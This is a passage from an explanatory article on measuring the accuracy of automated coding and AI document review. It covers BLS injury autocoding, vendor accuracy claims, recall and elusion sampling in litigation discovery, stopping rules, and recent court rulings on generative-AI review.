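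The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sets its thresholds to get as many codes right as possible, whereas an office that promises a maximum error rate sets them to stay within that rate. *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a set of 2019 slides by Measure, describes the BLS procedure. For every possible threshold, BLS combines the machine's codes for cases above it with the human codes for cases below it, and compares the result with the experts' codes. It then picks the threshold at which the most codes are right. If the machine is right in 70% of a group of cases and people in 60%, BLS should use the machine's codes, although 30% of them are wrong.

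This rule suits an agency whose alternative is fallible human coding, but it doesn't limit the error rate among the released codes. If 50 of the 1,000 cases lie between two candidate thresholds, only those 50 can show which threshold is better. If the machine codes 35 of them correctly and humans code 30 correctly, the difference could easily be chance. BLS would also need new expert-coded cases to estimate accuracy fairly at the threshold it chose.

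The slides recommend that BLS move slowly, hold back a sample of cases and keep reassessing the model, but they do not give the sample's size or results. Because ordinary coders are often wrong, BLS would need to have experts code this sample too or correct for reviewer error.

### New injuries and new codes

BLS increased automation gradually, starting with occupation codes. BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) gives the shares for each field. The last column below is their average:

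| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part of body | Source | Event | All six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 68% | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 50% | 66% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 95% | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 84% | 81% | 81% |

The two declines have different causes. BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data* explains that for 2020, people coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona", because the disease was new and common. This rule did not depend on the model's confidence. A model trained on earlier injuries might have coded a COVID-19 case wrongly with a high score, and the case would then have passed the threshold without review. In sampling terms, BLS made these cases a separate stratum and reviewed all of them. It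 later added the human-coded cases to the training data, and the automated share rose to about 92% for 2021 and 2022.

For 2023, BLS adopted a new version of its injury classification. It had to convert the old training data to the new codes, and some cases had no clear equivalent. The model reached the threshold less often, and the automated share fell to 81%. The share fell most for nature of injury, from 95% to 72%, but rose for occupation, which uses a separate classification.

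Sending more cases to people was a reasonable response to a less certain model, but the lower share of cases coded automatically does not show that the released codes were as accurate as before. The experts coded the 1,000 reference cases under an older version of the injury classification, so BLS would need new expert codes to measure accuracy under the new one. The model also changed type in 2018 and 2021, and each change, like the new classification, called for a new threshold and a new batch.

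### Figures from commercial systems

Companies sell similar software, but their published figures are harder to interpret. Inspirata says that its cancer-reporting product finds 99% of reportable cases (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of other reports (a specificity of 98%). At those rates, if 100 of a hospital's 1,000 reports were reportable, the software would flag 99 reports correctly and 18 wrongly. The company also cites 44 independent quality-control studies. A buyer still needs to test the software on its own reports, as the Seattle model's performance in Kentucky shows.

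*An agentic AI workflow for automated high fidelity curation of cancer diagnosis*, on the website of the health-data company Tempus, compares an AI system with people who extracted the same facts from patient records. For histology, the system's F1 score was 0.91. The score rose to 0.96 after reviewers re-examined the cases where the system and the people disagreed and corrected the mistakes they found in the human labels.

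Correcting the human labels is worthwhile, but reviewing only the disagreements can only raise the system's measured accuracy. Suppose the system and the people agree on 910 of 1,000 records, and the reviewers side with the system in 50 of the 90 disagreements. Its measured accuracy rises from 91% to 96%. If both made the same mistake in 20 of the 910 agreements, the true accuracy is 94%, but the reviewers would never see those 20. They should also check a random sample of the agreements, without seeing the agreed label, and use the result to correct the measured accuracy.

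Neither company's figures show how many of the outputs above the threshold are wrong, which an office needs to know when it releases those outputs without review. The test on Bangladeshi land records did report that number, and a buyer can ask a vendor to measure it on a random sample of the buyer's own documents.

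## How document review in litigation is validated

A company that is sued in the United States usually has to search its files and hand over the documents the other side requests. This stage, called discovery, can involve millions of emails, contracts and chat messages. For more than a decade, lawyers have shortened the work with technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from documents people have labelled and predicts which of the others are relevant. Some lawyers now have a generative model read each document and decide whether it is relevant.

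Both kinds of software divide the files into documents to hand over and documents to discard. Lawyers who check the selected documents can notice one that was wrongly included, but probably nobody will ever read one that was wrongly discarded, as with the pathology reports that a cancer registry's software rejects. The other side doesn't know that the discarded document exists, and the company may be glad to keep it hidden.

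Lawyers are poor judges of how much their searches miss. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff et al., 2026) describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers believed their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but the searches had found about 20%.

### Why low elusion can go with low recall

Lawyers use four measures to describe a review:

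- Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found.
- Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant.
- Richness is the share of all documents that are relevant.
- Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, which makes it the error rate of the discard pile.

Ahmadia and colleagues work through an invented case with a million documents. Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, but the arithmetic is easy to check:

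| Pile | Documents | Relevant | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 100,000 | 55,000 | 45,000 |
| Discarded | 900,000 | 45,000 | 855,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 900,000 |

Elusion is only 5% (45,000 out of 900,000), but recall is just 55% (55,000 out of 100,000). The software missed nearly half of the relevant documents even though it classified 91% of all documents correctly.

The two measures are linked by the richness of the collection and the share of documents discarded:

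recall = 1 − elusion · (share discarded) / richness

If half the documents in a collection were relevant and the software discarded half the collection, the same 5% elusion would mean 95% recall. A limit on elusion therefore means little unless the richness is known. In *James v. Cerebras*, a California case, the two sides agreed on a maximum elusion rate of 3%, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). If less than 3% of a collection is relevant, a review could discard every document and still meet that limit.

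### The 385-document sample

Many lawyers believe that a random sample of about 385 documents measures recall to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. The number comes from the usual formula for a proportion p:

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / 0.05²

n is 385 when p is 0.5, the least favourable value. But recall is a proportion of the relevant documents only, so, as Ahmadia and colleagues point out, the sample must contain 385 relevant documents. That takes a random sample of about 3,850 documents at 10% richness and about 19,250 at 2%. A sample of 385 from the million documents above would contain only 38 or 39 relevant ones, and its margin of error for recall would be about 16 points.

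A smaller sample can be enough if recall is high and relevant documents are common. In another example, a quarter of the collection is relevant, and a sample of 1,600 contains 400 relevant documents. The review had found 350 of them, so recall is 87.5%, give or take 3.3 percentage points.

Validation is much harder when richness, the share of documents that are relevant, is low. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, with an estimated 10,000 relevant ones based on an earlier sample. The software selects 8,500 documents. Reviewers then check 1,500 of the 491,500 discarded documents and find ten relevant ones, which suggests that the software missed about 3,290. Estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%.

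Even that interval is too optimistic, because it treats the total of 10,000 as exact. Reviewers can avoid relying on the total by also checking the selected pile, which is small. If they confirmed that about 6,710 of the 8,500 selected documents were relevant, recall would be between 53% and 80%, based on the same elusion interval.

Recall can still be low even if the sample from the discard pile contains no relevant documents. A clean sample of 300 limits elusion to 1%, but 1% of this discard pile is 4,915 documents, so recall could be as low as 58%. Ruling out recall below 80% would take a clean sample of about 880.

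Better statistical methods cannot reduce that number much. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that showing a discard pile of N₀ documents contains fewer than m relevant ones takes a number of checks that grows in proportion to N₀/m, even if the auditor adapts the sample along the way and reads every selected document. It also proves that labels from the selected pile alone cannot provide any useful upper limit on what the software missed.

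### Mistakes by the people who check

If reviewers overlook the same share of relevant documents in both piles, estimated recall doesn't change, because the counts of found and missed documents fall by the same proportion. False flags distort the estimate far more. If reviewers wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant documents in the collection of 500,000 as relevant, they would add about 4,900 apparent misses, and estimated recall would fall from 67% to 45%.

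Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that reviewers first label the sample blind, then look again at the documents where they and the software disagree. In this second look, reviewers see both labels and may change their own. This catches real mistakes, but like Tempus's corrections, it can only move the labels towards the software's decisions. Ahmadia and colleagues also recommend logging every change, which makes it possible to report recall before and after the second look.

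In many reviews, both software and people discard documents. Under continuous learning, the most common form of technology-assisted review (TAR), the software puts the most promising documents first, people read and label them, and the software learns from each label. Some relevant documents stay unread at the bottom of the ranking, and people wrongly label others as irrelevant. A sample of the unread documents cannot include the mislabelled ones, because people have already read them.

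ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by the consultant Douglas Forrest on the website of an e-discovery association, shows how much this could matter with an invented review of five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Labelled not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
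| Never read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

Sampling only the unread documents means treating every label as right, which gives an estimated recall of 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With stratified samples from all three groups, the estimate is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter audits, and the example assumes that people mislabelled 40% of the documents in the middle group. But the gaps were also large in the real reviews Forrest cites. In a 2024 study of 169,000 documents, sampling only the unread pile overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons. In a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, the estimate from the unread pile was 100% recall, while a blind check of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%.

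When a generative model decides on every document, there are no human-labelled discards unless lawyers later change some of its decisions. A random sample from the entire collection works whether or not such discards exist. It also avoids a problem with checking only discards, which is that reviewers know every document they see has already been rejected.

### Stopping when the sample first looks good

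With continuous learning, reviewers also have to decide when to stop reading. A common method is to draw a random sample before the review, have separate reviewers label it, and stop once the main review has found, say, 80% of the sample's relevant documents. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that this method tends to stop too early. Lewis worked for a vendor of review software.

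Suppose the sample contains ten relevant documents and the review stops when it reaches the eighth. Recall in the sample has just jumped from 70% to 80%, so the review stops just when the estimate looks best. True recall at that point averages 8/11, or 73%, and has a 68% chance of being below 80%. With 100 relevant documents in the sample, the average rises to 79%, but the chance of being below 80% is still 56%. Ordinary statistical tests have the same problem when results are checked repeatedly.

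Lewis and colleagues solve it by fixing the stopping point in advance. For a sample with r relevant documents, a recall target t and a risk α, the review stops at the jth of them, where j is the smallest number that satisfies:

Σ C(r, k) · t^k · (1 − t)^(r − k) ≥ 1 − α, summed over k from 0 to j − 1

Each relevant document in the sample has probability t of being among the first fraction t of relevant documents that the review reaches. The left side is therefore the probability that fewer than j of the r documents fall in that fraction, in which case the review reaches the jth of them only after recall has passed t. The team can check its progress as often as it likes because j is fixed.

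For a target of 80% and a risk of 5%, the rule gives these stopping points:

| Relevant documents in the sample | Found before stopping | Average recall at that point | Documents to sample at 10% richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 93% | 140 |
| 50 | 45 | 88% | 500 |
| 158 | 135 | 85% | 1,580 |
| 457 | 380 | 83% | 4,570 |

The guarantee requires extra reading because reviewers have to find more than 80% of the relevant documents on average to be confident of reaching 80%. A small sample takes less work to draw but makes them overshoot the target by more, and the last relevant documents are usually far apart in the ranking, so finding each one means reading many irrelevant ones.

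Lewis and colleagues measured this trade-off on about 161,000 news stories, using nine topics in place of legal requests and 100 random samples of each size. For one fairly common but hard topic, a sample with 14 relevant stories meant reading about 152,000 stories in the worst case, nearly the whole collection. The worst case required the least reading when the sample had 129 relevant stories. For another topic, the worst case required 14 times as much reading with 14 relevant stories in the sample as with 30.

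The smallest sample required the least reading for one very rare topic. Finding each relevant story for the sample meant reading about 410 others, while the software needed only 6,400 stories to find everything on the topic.

The rule assumes that the labels in the sample are correct. If the review has to find every relevant document in the sample, a single wrong label can keep people reading long after they should have stopped. A review that only has to find 45 of 50 can tolerate a few such mistakes, though each one still delays the end.

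Lewis and colleagues note that the rule also works for a ranking from a classifier, because it uses only the order of the documents. A company could rank its files by a generative model's relevance score, even an uncalibrated one, and select from the top down until the selection includes 45 of the 50 sampled documents.

In another common method, the team reviews documents until few relevant ones turn up, then samples the discard pile and stops if the sample is clean. If it isn't, the team uses the sample as training data, continues the review and tests again. Lewis and colleagues show that this repeated testing is also biased, much like rerunning a model until a batch passes.

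### Later stopping rules

Researchers have since tried to reduce the amount of reading further. In *Combining Counting Processes and Classification Improves a Stopping Rule*, Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023) took a rule that uses the rate at which relevant documents appear to decide when to stop reading, and improved it by adding a text classifier's predictions. The combined rule did better than several alternatives on medical, legal and news collections. Such a rule needs less sampling, but its estimate depends on how well the model fits the review, so it seems less suitable as evidence in court.

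Other recent stopping methods do not use a recall target. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, studied medical reviews of whether a diagnostic test is accurate enough to use. Their better rule stops once a 95% confidence interval for the test's accuracy lies entirely on one side of the required level. For false-positive rates, its conclusion matched that of the full evidence in 97% of 135 cases, after finding an average of 31% of the relevant studies. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) weighs the effort of more reading against the value of a better decision.

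These rules make sense when the person who reads the documents is the one who needs the answer. In discovery, the producing company reads the documents, but its opponent needs them. If the company stopped once it thought the evidence was clear, it would be judging that evidence on its opponent's behalf.

### What American courts have required

The federal rules require a reasonable search proportionate to the needs of the case and set no minimum recall. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck wrote the first opinion approving computer-assisted review. He accepted it "in appropriate cases" and required lawyers to design a suitable process with quality control testing.

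The defendant had about three million documents and planned to train the software on 2,399 chosen at random, according to the law firm Olshan. A sample of that size measures richness, the share of documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points. But if richness were 1%, the sample would contain only about 24 relevant documents, far too few to measure recall precisely.

*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided on 30 June 2026, applied the same approach to generative AI. Subscribers had accused LinkedIn of monopolising a market. LinkedIn planned to filter its files with 25 search strings and have Relativity's generative tool, aiR, make the final decision on each remaining document. People would check samples of each type of decision. The subscribers asked for elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of human reviewers.

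Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied discovery into LinkedIn's use of Relativity aiR for two reasons, which eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes at length. First, an earlier order in the case required the parties to disclose only whether they would use technology-assisted review (TAR), and Beeler treated aiR as a form of TAR. Second, the subscribers had not shown a "specific deficiency" in the documents LinkedIn handed over. They had pointed only to the size of the filtered collection, 204,444 documents, which Beeler held was not enough.

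The decision did not find that LinkedIn's review had worked well, and it does not bind other courts. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had marked irrelevant. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) describes courts as split on how much a company must reveal.

In the passenger assault cases against Uber and in a dispute over insulin prices, judges rejected plans to sample only the unread documents and required samples from all three groups in Forrest's table. The Uber court also required the company to disclose recall and richness but set no minimum for either.

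### Whether the other side should see the figures

Lawyers who welcome the *Schulte* decision argue that a company knows its own files best and should be free to choose how to search them. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) says that a party demanding an audit should first produce evidence that relevant material is missing. Questions about the search rarely affect who should win the case, and answering them costs money. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) adds that generative AI is just another prediction engine in an established process, so it needs no special rules.

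Confidentiality is also a concern, because a prompt that tells a model which documents matter can reveal how the lawyers see the case. Ahmadia and colleagues warn that companies may avoid useful tools if they fear having to disclose such prompts. Figures from a low-richness collection may also do little to settle a dispute, since both sides can find support in an interval as wide as 41% to 83%.

The main argument for access is that the opponent has few other ways to discover a bad review. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's proof applies directly because the opponent sees only selected documents, which cannot show how much the software missed. Forrest lists some outside clues, such as emails that mention a missing attachment, unexplained gaps in dates, or documents that a third party hands over but the company does not. These can reveal a specific deficiency, but they would not reveal a missing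 relevant memo that no other document mentions.

The company also has little reason to look hard for its own mistakes. Lewis and colleagues observe that a litigant required to hand over 80% of the relevant documents might prefer to hand over none, and gains nothing if its supplier delivers 90%.

The case for disclosing validation figures seems stronger than the case for disclosing prompts, because sample counts do not reveal a legal strategy. Even Ahmadia and colleagues, most of whom work for the company that makes aiR, consider overall results suitable for disclosure and recommend reporting them with confidence intervals. Disclosure adds little burden if a company is already checking samples, as LinkedIn said it was.

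An elusion rate alone would not be enough. The opponent needs to know the size of each pile, how many documents were sampled from it, how many of those were relevant, and how many times the company repeated the test. The count should include documents that search terms removed before the software was applied. In *Schulte*, an elusion estimate for aiR's discards would have missed any relevant documents that the 25 search strings had filtered out. If search terms keep 50% of the relevant documents and the software then finds 70% of those, overall recall is 35%.

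For now, the surest way to get these figures is for the parties to agree to share them before the review starts. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts two cases. In *Schulte*, the parties negotiated their order in 2023 and included no provisions for generative AI. In *James v. Cerebras*, both sides agreed to share their prompts, validation results and elusion rates, and to let the opponent sample documents excluded when a company combines search terms with AI review.
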